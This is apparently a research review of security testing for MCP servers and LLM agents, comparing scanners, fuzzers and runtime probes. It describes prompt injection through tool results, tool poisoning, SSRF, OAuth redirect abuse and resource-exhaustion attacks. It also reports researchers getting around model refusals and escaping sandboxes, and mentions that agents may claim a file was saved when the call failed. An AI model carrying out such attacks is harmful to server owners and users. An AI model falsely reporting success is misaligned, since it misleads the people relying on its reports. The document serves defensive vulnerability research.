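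Newer models have done better on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. That result covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and a more persistent or better-adapted attacker might succeed more often.

### Mistakes in scanning descriptions

Scanning descriptions takes much less effort than these tests, but a scanner that looks for suspicious phrases can't distinguish an attack from ordinary documentation. Cankurt ran the pattern rules in Cisco's MCP scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools and judged six of the 27 findings to be genuine concerns. All eight findings labeled "prompt injection", including the one in context7, were ordinary instructions about the order of tool calls.

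Other errors came from matching words without considering their meaning. One rule searched for HTML script tags and flagged a tool described as removing them. Another treated the word "name" as a sign that a tool was stealing personal data, and flagged a tool that returned a project's name.

Even the six genuine concerns were about powerful functions, such as searching the user's disk or running database commands, and none was a hidden instruction. The count is uncertain because Cankurt was the only reviewer and classified one finding about a database tool as a false positive in one place and a genuine concern in another. Without that finding, five of the 27 would count as genuine concerns.

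Cankurt's "false positive rate" of about 78% is the share of findings that were wrong, so precision was 22%. The share of sound tools wrongly flagged is much lower. If all the unflagged tools were sound, the 21 wrong findings would affect at most about 5% of sound tools.

Text scanners also miss attacks. A rule that looks for certain phrases can fail when an attacker words the same instruction differently. Some tools have no description to scan; DCIChecker found none for 2,170 of the 19,200 tools it collected. A description can also change after the scan. Even a scanner that classified every description correctly would miss instructions that arrive later in a tool's results. In the Gemini CLI tests, the attack text arrived in the reply from a security-scanning tool.

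## What an observed effect on a running server proves

An attack on an agent such as Gemini CLI tests the model, the host and the tools together. To test only an MCP server, a tester can send it a `tools/call` message by hand, without the model or the host. The same outcome therefore supports different conclusions in the two tests.

| Kind of probe | If the effect occurs | If it does not occur |
|---|---|---|
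| Direct call to the server | This copy of the server lets this input have this effect. | This input failed on this copy, in its current state. |
| Request through an agent | This model and host can make the harmful call, and the server carries it out. | The model, the host or the server stopped the attempt. |

A direct call is the better test of a handler because the tester controls every argument. If a call to `write_file` creates a file outside the project folder, the handler allows writes outside that folder. But like SCAN-MCP's confirmed tool chains, this result doesn't show how often a model would make the same call.

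A failed test through an agent is harder to interpret, because the model may have caused the failure instead of the handler. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested agents for flaws that let an attacker exhaust memory or disk space. In one case, the conversation would exceed the model's maximum input length before the attack could succeed. The same agent might be vulnerable with a model that accepts longer inputs.

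A log of the tool calls removes much of this ambiguity. For each flaw that ChainFuzzer reports, Wu and colleagues keep the prompt, the sequence of tool calls and evidence of the effect. A tester can use this record to send the same calls directly to the tools. If the effect recurs, the tools allow it regardless of the model. If a failed attempt's log contains no call to the target tool, the attempt is not evidence that the handler is safe.

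### Oracles, from strongest to weakest

A hook on the dangerous function, like those in VIPER-MCP, usually gives the strongest evidence. It records that the function ran and what argument it received. However, hooks cover only the functions the tester chose to watch, and the tester must control the machine.

A monitor in the operating system's kernel can cover more, because programs go through the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to networks. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, which runs a server in a container, sends it hostile arguments and records these operations. The capabilities that mcp-sec-audit reports, such as writing files, may be ones the server needs for legitimate work.

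In one test, mcp-sec-audit's runtime monitoring flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers. But five received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their planted flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The monitor may have been recording activity common to all five, such as starting up, instead of the flaws. The test included no secure servers, so it can't show whether one would have scored lower.

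A harmless marker can provide good evidence without access to the program's internals. The tester tries to make the server create a file with a unique name, contact a machine that the tester controls, or return a string from a place that outsiders should not be able to reach. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a test of the last kind, in which auth-fetch-mcp, a server that fetches web pages, returned a secret marker from a simulated internal service. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), a public vulnerability record, explains that the server checked for private addresses but failed to recognize one way of writing the machine's own address.

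An outbound request to the tester's machine is weaker evidence than a returned secret. A proxy or a link-checking service, rather than the handler, might have sent it. Even if the handler did send it, the request shows only that the server can reach the public internet, whereas the worst SSRF attacks reach private machines. If no request arrives, the handler may still be flawed, because a firewall may have blocked its request.

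Differences in response size or delay are even less direct evidence, because the tester has to infer their cause. One test in Corvus, Padilla's testing framework, sends a file path instead of the value a server uses to keep its place in a long list. The test treats any change in response length as a positive signal, but a server that correctly rejected the path with an error message could also return a response of a different length.

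The weakest oracle is a model's assessment of the transcript. An agent may report that it saved a file when the call failed, and a model given only the conversation can't check the disk. Luo and colleagues' testing system, AgentDoS, uses a model's scores to help choose which prompts to revise, but decides from a measured effect whether an attack worked.

People can also read too much into a transcript. Padilla put text into a tool argument on a server called frootai, and the text appeared word for word in a model's later replies. Padilla concluded that an attacker had full control over the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives its model. The repetition is good evidence that the text reached the model, but control would require the model to follow an instruction in that text.

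### What *Exposed by Design* found

Padilla searched for live MCP servers in four scans between July 15 and July 24, 2026, using eleven sources, including package registries, web certificate records and internet-wide search engines. Padilla confirmed 640 distinct servers by completing MCP's opening handshake with each, and tested 414 of them with Corvus. The rest refused the probes, returned unusable responses or had gone offline.

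Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. A server's disappearance is not evidence that its code was repaired, because the same code may reappear at another address.

The study reports 68 vulnerabilities, which Padilla checked by hand and filed as security advisories. Nineteen were public when Padilla wrote the paper, and the other 49 were still under embargo to give maintainers time to respond.

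Leaving out authentication, Corvus's counts for all categories add up to 275, about four times the number of advisories. They include 47 servers flagged for tool poisoning, 38 for command injection and 29 for SSRF. The total can count the same server in several categories, and it includes flags that were not confirmed as flaws. Padilla did not measure the precision of Corvus's tests and advises readers to treat their counts as estimates.

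Padilla also counted 687 tools for running shell commands "without access controls" across the 640 servers. The count is based on the tools' descriptions and names, such as `run_command`. Such a name is a good reason to investigate, but the tool might accept only a few fixed commands or run them on a disposable machine.

Padilla excluded servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which would have removed many of those that enforce OAuth. This helps explain why 380 of the 414 servers tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

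A larger survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a lower figure. Of the 7,973 live servers it examined, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, but many of those still required a credential. In Padilla's July 21 scan, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) offered tools without any credential, but Padilla's discussion calls 91.8% the "rate of unauthenticated servers".

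Both surveys relied on the opening handshake to recognize servers. The July 2026 version of MCP removed that handshake, so anyone repeating either survey will need another method. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that version four days after Padilla's last scan.

### A reply that took 11.9 seconds

One of Padilla's three published case studies concerns epwforge, a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any web address. Padilla gave it the address of the instance metadata service, which gives a machine in Amazon's cloud information about itself, sometimes including credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and that the server's cloud credentials were therefore accessible.

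The delay suggests that the tool tried to connect instead of rejecting the address immediately. The fix, a list of approved domains, is also consistent with a missing address check. But neither fact shows that the metadata service replied, since a program can take a long time when nothing answers.

Amazon's documentation describes such delays. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, quotes a warning that when a program asks this service for an access token and gets no response, its retries can cause a delay, especially in a container. A comment in Amazon's development kit, published on Docs.rs, warns that default settings make requests from Docker containers time out. These warnings concern programs that request tokens, which `fetch_url` may not have done, but they show that a request to this address can be slow even when it makes no contact with the service. If epwforge was running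 outside Amazon's cloud, there may have been no such service to contact.

Padilla describes the 0.3-second baseline both as the time for an unreachable address and as the time for a benign request. If the benign request was to a working website, 11.9 seconds is about what one might expect from a connection that timed out. If the baseline address was unreachable, the difference suggests that the network handled the two addresses differently, but it doesn't show that the metadata service answered.

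A response containing recognizable metadata would be much stronger evidence. Corvus accepts such a response as confirmation, but Padilla says the study retrieved no metadata from the service. A tester could avoid the ethical problem by running a private copy of epwforge beside a simulated metadata service that returns a marker. That test could confirm the flaw in the handler, but it could not show what the original server's network allowed.

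Another case study relies on response size. Padilla added an always-true condition to a search on lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document search server, and received a much larger response. SQL injection would produce this result if the condition made the database return every row, but a search function that treated the added text as ordinary search words might also return more results. Sending a similar input with an always-false condition would help distinguish these explanations. The maintainer released a patch, which makes a real flaw more likely.

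### Facts about a deployment

Padilla argues that source code can't show which access controls a deployed server enforces. The argument also applies to the operator's settings and the server's behavior in use. The version running on a live server may also differ from the one in a public registry.

Zhou and colleagues found servers that supported a login but did not enforce it. Of the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration for OAuth, 32 required no authentication. Another server, intended for internal use, let anyone who could connect search more than 5,000 customer records. An auditor reading that server's code might have noticed the missing login, but might not have known that the server was on the public internet.

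Static analysis can sometimes establish such facts also, because it includes reading configuration, which controls much of a deployment. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes a setting that determines whether metadata requests require a token. An auditor with access to the cloud account could read this setting without probing the server.

The relevant setting may be outside the server's repository. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, an account-wide default can automatically apply the token requirement to new machines. An auditor would therefore need the account's settings as well as the code, and would have to know that nobody had changed the machine since it launched. An owner can often provide all of this, but an outside researcher usually has to probe the running server.

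In each of the three case studies, a tool argument reaches a dangerous operation (a database query, a web request or a prompt template) without an adequate check. Taint analysis looks for this kind of path, although an analyser might need a custom rule for the prompt template. This casts doubt on Padilla's claim that source code analysis alone would not have found the flaws. The live tests added evidence that strangers could reach the flawed tools on deployed servers.

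Live tests of authentication can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers, partly by sending altered login requests and checking whether the servers accepted them. Manual review found that 54 of the 379 alerts were false. In 43 of those, the testing tool had stopped after five redirects and missed a later check. A server can therefore appear to accept a bad request at one step but reject it at a later one.

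All 119 servers tested had at least one confirmed flaw. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a login link. If the victim approved the request, the attacker would receive the code that grants access. The result doesn't show that every OAuth server has such a flaw, because the researchers tested only servers that advertised automatic registration and excluded 316 with strict company access controls.

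### Accounts, damage and permission

Many servers won't start, or won't do anything useful, without an account, an access key or a database. A tester might supply a fake key to get the server running, but its tools may then fail before they reach the flawed code. These failures can look like successful defenses unless the tester first checks that an ordinary request works.

Testing a live server avoids this setup work but can harm real data. An always-true condition in a search may only return too many documents, but the same condition in a delete command could delete every record. Testers can't always tell from a tool's name and description which kind of command its handler runs. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped once they confirmed a vulnerable condition. When a full attack required taking over someone else's account, they completed it only in a controlled environment.

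Probing a running server also raises the question of permission. Padilla tested servers that were publicly reachable and required no credentials, limited the number of connections, and disclosed flaws to maintainers before publishing them. These precautions reduce the risk of harm, but leaving a server open does not mean its owner consents to hostile input. An auditor working for the owner can get consent in advance, but should also check which outside services the tools will contact, because those services belong to someone else.

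Padilla left out denial-of-service tests, which try to make a server unavailable, because a successful test on a live server could interrupt service for other users.

### Using up memory and disk space

Luo and colleagues ran such tests on local copies of 20 open-source agents. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. One agent could download files on request. A 30-second time limit kept each download to about 300 MB, and another limit capped the requests per session. But the agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk by repeatedly starting new sessions. With 10 GB free, that would take about 34 such downloads.

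AgentDoS first uses static analysis to find operations that store data in memory or on disk, and to determine when the agent releases that data. An attacker has to exhaust short-lived data's resources with one request, while data that lasts for a session, or is never deleted, can build up over many requests. A model then writes prompts aimed at each operation. AgentDoS chooses which prompt to revise next using the score:

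*S* = 0.5*F* + 0.5*R* − *N*

*F* measures how close the prompt came to triggering the target operation, *R* is the increase in memory or disk use as a percentage of the machine's total, and *N* is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected that prompt. *R* uses the peak increase during the request for short-lived data and the increase that remains afterward for other data.

AgentDoS uses the score only to guide its search, and reports a flaw when the agent stops responding while carrying out the target operation. The link to a specific operation matters because an agent could also stop responding if its model provider failed. Luo and colleagues reviewed all 36 reports by hand and judged them correct.

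A hook that only detects whether an operation ran would be a poor test for this class of flaw. AgentFuzz, the earlier system for testing agents, found only three of 38 known flaws when the researchers gave it the same targets and the same test for unresponsiveness. For 30 of the 35 flaws it missed, its prompts reached the target operation but didn't use enough memory or disk space to disable the agent.

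The result also depends on the test machine. Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum hardware its developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if they specified none. Several of the test files were about 30 GB. A request that disables a machine this small might do no harm on a larger one, though files that nobody deletes will eventually fill any disk.

AgentDoS's recall is less certain than its precision. Luo and colleagues manually examined 103 of the operations it had not flagged, about 5% of the total. The user couldn't control 98 of them. In one case, the model's input limit prevented the attack, two would have taken too long to exploit, and two were real flaws that AgentDoS had missed. In one of their examples, the agent SuperAGI deleted downloaded files after each session, but an attacker could use path traversal to save them outside the folder it emptied.

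Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS had a recall of 94.7% (36 of 38), but this counts only the two missed flaws found in a 5% sample of the unflagged operations. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 40 in total and found roughly half of all the flaws. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but 94.7% is probably much too high.

An agent can also waste resources without becoming unresponsive. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that uses chains of tool calls to greatly increase an agent's resource use while the agent still completes most of its tasks. AgentDoS's oracle would miss such an attack if the agent kept responding. To detect it, a tester would have to compare the number of tool calls, the amount of text processed or the cost with those of a normal run.

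## Using source analysis to aim the probe

AgentDoS uses static analysis to choose operations worth attacking, then aims each prompt at one of them, an approach called directed fuzzing. It combines the two methods because static analysis alone can't show that an attack works, and a tester without the source code may never call the flawed tool.

### From a target in the code to a working request

Directed fuzzing of an agent repeats the same few steps for each target:

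1. Static analysis picks a sink and identifies the tool that leads to it.
2. A model writes requests in ordinary language that should make the agent call that tool.
3. The agent carries out each request on a test copy of the software, while instruments record which tools it called, with what arguments, and whether the data reached the sink.
4. The system scores the attempts, chooses a promising one and revises it.
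5. The loop ends when the oracle registers a success or the time runs out.

Suppose the target is the path traversal in `write_file`. If the agent calls `execute_command` instead, the request needs different wording. If the agent calls `write_file` with a path inside the project folder, the wording is fine but the path has to change. A tester who saw only the agent's final reply might not be able to tell these failures apart.

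Conventional directed fuzzers prefer inputs that get close to the target, measured in steps through the program's code. Liu and colleagues explain why this works poorly for agents. Indirect calls leave gaps in the graph, so the distance is often unknown. Two tools can also be equally far from the target in the code, although a request for one of them is much closer in meaning to the request that would work. Their system, AgentFuzz, therefore scores each request as

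*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the code that ran matches the purpose of the target tool. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest distance from that code to the sink. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or another aimed along the same path, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Since *D* is at most 1 until an attempt reaches the sink, the model's rating affects the score far more than the distance does. The results suggest this emphasis is right. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 without the model's rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random.

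AgentFuzz rewords a request using a model that is given the earlier attempts. To change a tool's argument, it can also use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. If an attempt stops at a condition in the code, such as the keyword check in the document-search tool described earlier, the solver finds a value that would pass. AgentFuzz then finds the part of the request that became the tool's argument and replaces it with that value.

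### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that accept requests over the web. Static analysis found 828 dangerous operations in them, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. The tool reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and manual review confirmed all of them. The work took 69 hours of computing, or about two hours per flaw.

AgentFuzz's test inputs are harmless, so the model might accept them but refuse a real attack. Liu and colleagues therefore tried damaging inputs by hand on local copies and eventually exploited all 34 flaws. For 14 of these, they first had to get around the model's instructions or refusals, and for five they had to escape a restricted environment for running code.

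The comparison with LLMSmith, described earlier, is strong evidence that running the agent removes false alarms, since AgentFuzz raised none and LLMSmith's precision was 3%. It is weaker evidence that running the agent finds more flaws, because LLMSmith might have found as many as 26 flaws instead of ten with a longer list of dangerous functions.

AgentFuzz's reported recall of 97% also needs caution because it is measured against 35 known flaws, nearly all of which AgentFuzz had found itself. The manual review mentioned earlier found one real flaw among 83 unreported operations. At that rate, all 794 unreported operations would contain about ten flaws, and AgentFuzz would have found roughly 78% of the total. One missed flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but it shows how much measured recall depends on where the list of known flaws comes from.

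### Aiming at a sequence of tools

ChainFuzzer, built by Wu and colleagues, targets chains of tools. It begins with a tool whose input can reach a dangerous operation and works backward to other tools that could supply that input. A model then writes a harmless request that should lead the agent through the whole sequence.

Agents often stray from the intended chain. They may skip a step, choose another tool or fail to create a file that a later tool needs. ChainFuzzer compares the log of each run with the intended chain, identifies the likely cause and edits the responsible part of the request. It accepts a request only after the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. On a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the chain in 27% of runs with the original requests and in 95% with the edited ones.

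ChainFuzzer adds an attack only after the harmless version works, so the tester already knows that the agent can carry out the sequence. If the attack then fails, the likely cause is a refusal, a change to the argument or a defense in one of the tools.

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular agents with 998 tools. It extracted 2,388 candidate chains, produced reliable requests for 2,213 of them and reported 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Attackers could trigger 225 flaws through their own requests and the other 140 through outside content, such as a web page. The test took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens, the units of text that models process.

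According to Wu and colleagues, 302 of the 365 flaws (82.74%) need several tools, but that share may be too high. ChainFuzzer targeted only 199 tools with dangerous operations, so many of the flaws must share a last tool with another flaw, and one repair could remove several of them. ChainFuzzer also requires that the last tool's own input can reach the dangerous operation, so for some chains an attacker might get the same effect by calling that tool alone. Zha and colleagues checked for this when they confirmed SCAN-MCP's chains, but Wu and colleagues report no such check.

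The count also mixes two standards of evidence. For 121 command injections, a third of the total, ChainFuzzer's oracle requires only that text influenced by the attacker reach the function that runs commands. For flaws such as SQL injection, it also requires a visible effect.

### VIPER-MCP's search of 39,884 repositories

VIPER-MCP applies directed fuzzing to MCP servers. A model gives each attempt two scores out of 10, one for whether the agent called the right tool and one for how far the attacker's value traveled toward the sink. Much like AgentFuzz, the system adds the scores and subtracts penalties for repeated selection. It then revises either the wording or the argument, depending on which is limiting the attempt. Sun and colleagues keep the two kinds of revision separate because a change that improves one can worsen the other.

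VIPER-MCP's test of context-sync, a server whose `git` tool puts a path into a shell command, shows why feedback is needed. In the first round, the agent called the right tool but supplied an ordinary path. By the third, VIPER-MCP had generated an argument that would exploit the flaw, but the agent rewrote it into a harmless one before sending it to the server. The final reply alone might not have revealed the change, but VIPER-MCP detected it by comparing the intended argument with the one in the recorded tool call. It obtained an observable effect in the eighth round.

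Calling the handler directly would have avoided most of those rounds but would not have shown that someone who controls only the agent's input text can exploit the flaw.

VIPER-MCP's search of 39,884 repositories found the 106 previously unknown flaws mentioned earlier, and 67 of them had received CVE identifiers by the time Sun and colleagues wrote the paper. Servers that depend on unavailable outside services could not always run, so the search was less complete than the number of repositories suggests.

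VIPER-MCP launched servers in isolation, called their tools through an agent and recorded what happened. Sun and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the developers. In a comparison of earlier research, Padilla lists VIPER-MCP as using static analysis and a language model, but wrongly as having no dynamic testing and no disclosure of flaws. Padilla's text correctly makes the narrower point that VIPER-MCP did not test deployed servers.

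### A benchmark built partly from its own finds

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other systems on their 130 flawed and 130 sound servers. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without guidance from its code, using three agents in the roles of hacker, auditor and supervisor. In this test, Cisco's scanner relied on a model to judge tool descriptions and other information about the server. All three systems used GPT-5.4.

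| System | Flawed servers flagged (of 130) | False negative rate | Sound servers flagged (of 130) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 63.8% | 56 | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 35 | 73.1% | 32 | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 7.7% | 0 | 0% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more sound servers than flawed ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged nearly equal numbers of each. On this test, a warning from either system was almost no help in telling whether a server had one of these flaws. MCPSafetyScanner often treated an ordinary ability, such as access to files, as evidence of a compromise, and without the code it often failed to reach the flawed handler. Cisco's scanner worked from descriptions, so it couldn't trace how data moved through the code.

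However, the test favored VIPER-MCP, which had already found the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers during the large search. The other 63 servers came from public vulnerability records.

The ten misses are probably all among the 63 other servers. Sun and colleagues report that the missed flaws are of types VIPER-MCP does not look for, so it could not have discovered them originally. If it caught all 67 of its own finds again, its false negative rate on the other 63 servers was 16%, about twice the published 7.7%.

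Even 16% would be far below the other two systems' rates on the full set. But it may understate the rate for MCP servers in general, because Sun and colleagues included only servers they could run. Servers that need a paid account or a private database are harder to probe, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how VIPER-MCP would do on them.

### How much the source analysis helps

All three groups removed parts of their systems and repeated the tests. The table gives the number of flaws that AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer found, and the number of flawed servers on which VIPER-MCP succeeded.

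| System | What the researchers removed or replaced | Full system | Reduced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | First requests based on the source code, replaced by stock prompts | 34 | 19 |
| AgentFuzz | All revision of requests | 34 | 25 |
| ChainFuzzer | The search for links between tools | 365 | 63 |
| ChainFuzzer | Repair of requests using the logs | 365 | 96 |
| VIPER-MCP | The step that matches each static alert to a tool | 120 | 85 |
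| VIPER-MCP | Choice of requests by score, replaced by random choice | 120 | 77 |
| VIPER-MCP | Separate revision of wording and arguments | 120 | 86 |

AgentFuzz found 25 of its 34 flaws without revising any requests, so a good first request was often enough. Replacing its first requests with stock prompts worsened results more than removing all later revisions. For VIPER-MCP, random selection worsened results slightly more than removing the match between alerts and tools. VIPER-MCP's targets may have needed more attempts, as context-sync did, but the AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

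ChainFuzzer's drop to 63 flaws is less informative, because the full result included exactly 63 single-tool flaws and a system that no longer looks for chains can hardly be expected to report any chains.

All of these tests kept some static analysis. VIPER-MCP without the matching step still had the file and line of each suspected flaw, and AgentFuzz with stock prompts still had its list of targets. The results therefore show the value of particular information from the code, such as the name of the flawed tool, but not the full difference between directed and undirected probing.

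Obtaining this information takes little time compared with probing. On a random sample of 500 servers, VIPER-MCP's static analysis averaged 83 seconds per server. Its probing averaged 813 seconds, most of which went to waiting for models and running the agent. With other overhead, the total was 926 seconds, or about 15 minutes. At those rates, one machine working through all 39,884 repositories in turn would need about 38 days for static analysis alone and 14 months for the whole process.

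### Requiring both methods or accepting either

Someone with results from both methods can report a flaw only if static analysis and probing both support it, or report it if either does. In the following invented example, 100 servers have a flaw, 200 do not, and the two methods make mistakes independently of each other.

| Rule for reporting a server | Flawed servers found | Flawed servers missed | Sound servers flagged | Precision |
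|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Probing alone | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Both methods agree | 48 | 52 | 4 | 92% |
| Either method is enough | 92 | 8 | 56 | 62% |

Reporting a flaw only when static analysis and runtime probing both find it removes most false alarms, because both methods would have to wrongly flag a sound server. But it also misses any flaw that either method misses. Reporting everything that either method finds misses only the flaws that both miss, but it keeps every false alarm from each method.

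The exact numbers assume that the two methods are independent, but two limits hold even if they aren't. Requiring both methods to report a flaw misses at least as many flaws as the weaker method alone, and accepting a report from either misses at most as many as the stronger one. The effect on precision is less certain, because requiring agreement won't remove a false alarm that both methods raise.

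A directed fuzzer that reports only confirmed flaws follows the stricter rule, but its probe depends on its static stage. The static stage gives the probe a target, so the probe should miss fewer flaws than it would without one. However, the probe can also miss flaws because the static stage missed them. VIPER-MCP uses the static results to choose which functions its hooks monitor. If those results omit a dangerous function, the hooks would record nothing even if the probe happened to trigger it.

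An independent test shows these losses on real servers. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that sends hostile values straight to tools and uses a model only to prepare the tests. The fuzzer uses each tool's description to determine what counts as a violation. If a tool is described as returning a file within the workspace, for example, reading a file elsewhere is a violation even if the program reports success. The researchers ran both the fuzzer and VIPER-MCP on 273 servers for which they had any credentials and services needed.

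VIPER-MCP's static stage flagged 48 of the servers, and its probing confirmed an exploit on 11. ToFu had hand-checked findings on 118 servers, including 36 of the 48. On some of those 36, ToFu may have found a different flaw from the one VIPER-MCP suspected, so the overlap doesn't prove that VIPER-MCP's alerts were right. But individual cases show that the stricter rule discarded real flaws.

On directus-mcp, for instance, VIPER-MCP's static stage found the path behind an SSRF flaw, but its agent called the tool with a harmless public web address, so the probe could not confirm the flaw. ToFu later confirmed it. On a WordPress server, VIPER-MCP missed an SSRF flaw that ToFu found, because the static stage found no path. A list of VIPER-MCP's confirmed results would omit both flaws, even though the probe caused the first miss and the source analysis caused the second.

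About 71% of ToFu's 253 findings belong to types that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as text from an outsider that a tool repeats without making it safe to display. The low number of confirmations therefore doesn't mean that VIPER-MCP missed every other flaw it was built to find. Ananto and colleagues also limited VIPER-MCP to ten rounds of probing, and more rounds might have confirmed more flaws.

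The same test shows how both stages can make the same mistake. Four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed exploits were in tools meant to run code or commands, which Sun and colleagues exclude from their definition of a vulnerability. A second stage can catch these cases only if it applies that exclusion, since observing the effect again doesn't show whether the effect was allowed.

### Whether a model should start from a static report

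A model that audits code could follow the same plan as a directed fuzzer, taking a list of static findings and investigating each one. OpenAI decided against this for Codex Security and gives three reasons:

- A list of findings shows where another tool has already looked. An agent that starts there may spend too much effort on the same code and miss flaws that the tool can't represent.
- Findings contain assumptions about which checks work and which data can be trusted. An agent that receives them may only confirm or dismiss each finding instead of investigating the code for itself.
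- If the agent starts with another tool's results, its developers can't easily tell what it discovered on its own, which makes it harder to measure and improve.

OpenAI offers no measurements of these effects, but VIPER-MCP's misses illustrate the first well. Its static stage looked for three types of flaw, so its probe looked for the same three. OpenAI accepts that existing findings can help with narrow, known types of flaw, the kind that AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP target. OpenAI's argument applies mainly to an auditor meant to find flaws that nobody has listed.

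*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports that general-purpose agents had better recall than several specialized systems, partly because they could explore a project more freely. One specialized system, RepoAudit, used a model to extract paths through the code and then applied fixed rules to them, so a mistake in a path carried over into the verdict. But the general-purpose agents struggled with complex files and large amounts of code. The paper recommends supporting them with program analysis, including explicit conditions for each path and a way to check and revise the paths a model proposes.

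Running the program can correct some of the assumptions behind OpenAI's second reason. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a static report and writes an input meant to trigger the flaw. The system runs the input and returns a record of which code it reached. If the input never reached the suspicious code, the agent can use that record to correct its error and try again.

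Source analysis can aim the probe only at flaws that the static tool reports. The agent gives false alarms a second check when it tests those findings. But if the tool wrongly accepts a sanitizer as adequate, it removes the path from its report, and the agent may never test the flaw.

Agents that sort through a scanner's warnings also can't recover flaws that the scanner never reported. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares three kinds of these agents and cites an earlier system, LLM4SA, that improved precision by giving a model the findings along with the surrounding code. This is close to the design OpenAI rejected, but it makes sense for a team with thousands of unread warnings that first needs to find the real ones.

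It is also unclear how much a model gains from static facts. In a preliminary experiment, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on short Python programs and checked 1,257 claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values that arose during a run, such as the length of a string. Static analysis therefore had no structural errors to correct, but a record of the run could have helped with the errors about values. Short programs are an easy case, however, and the result may not hold for a repository in which a value passes through dozens of files.

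OpenAI's third reason is a practical difficulty for people developing an auditor. They can address it by running the system with and without the static report and comparing the results, as the makers of the three fuzzers did with parts of their own systems. Someone who only wants to know about flaws in a server has little reason to care which component found them.

The dispute is narrower than the title of OpenAI's post suggests. OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security says the product complements rather than replaces static tools, which still provide "broad deterministic coverage". A team can run a static scanner and a model-based auditor separately, so that the auditor starts without the scanner's assumptions. The team can then compare the findings and investigate anything that either one reports.

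Codex Security also marks the suspected flaws it reproduces as validated. If it fails to reproduce one, it keeps the finding in the results as unvalidated, with a log of what it tried. Readers with little time can start with the validated findings, then review the others if they are worried about missed flaws.

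## How often scanners are right when their findings are checked

Most scanner findings never get the check that Codex Security gives its validated ones. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) studied how far people can trust such findings. They assembled a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers, called MCPZoo, and built a system of cooperating model-driven agents that work out what a server needs, try to start it, and repair whatever fails. This made more than 37,000 of the servers (58%) available for runtime testing.

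Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

A warning that applies to nearly every server is of little use, even if it flags every flawed one. If 96.89% of servers are flagged and *p* is the share of all servers that are flawed, then at most *p*/0.9689, or about 1.03*p*, of the flagged servers are flawed. For example, if 30% of all servers were flawed, at most about 31% of the flagged ones would be.

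Most flagged servers could still have a real flaw despite this result, because one server can have many alerts. If a server had five alerts and each had an independent 40% chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be 92%.

### Precision by class of flaw

Precision can also differ greatly between classes of flaw, which a single overall figure doesn't show. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran a pattern-based scanner on the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, then checked 42 findings from each of seven classes by hand.

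| Class | What the finding claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | The server accepts any version of a package. | 93% |
| Token passthrough | The server forwards a caller's access token to another service. | 79% |
| Unauthenticated exposure | The server listens on a network without a login. | 71% |
| Unvalidated fetch | The server fetches an address without checking it (SSRF). | 71% |
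| Insecure secrets | The code handles passwords or keys unsafely. | 38% |
| Ambient authority | The server has broader access than it needs. | 24% |
| Command injection | An argument can change a command. | 17% |

Precision was highest for flaws that can be identified almost entirely from the matched text. An unpinned dependency, for example, is visible in one line of a configuration file. Command injection depends on where a value came from and what happened to it before it reached the shell, which pattern matching can't determine. The scanner was therefore least reliable on command injection, which made up about half of the 53 known flaws in Shi and colleagues' collection, and most reliable on unpinned dependencies, which Kraishan rates as low severity.

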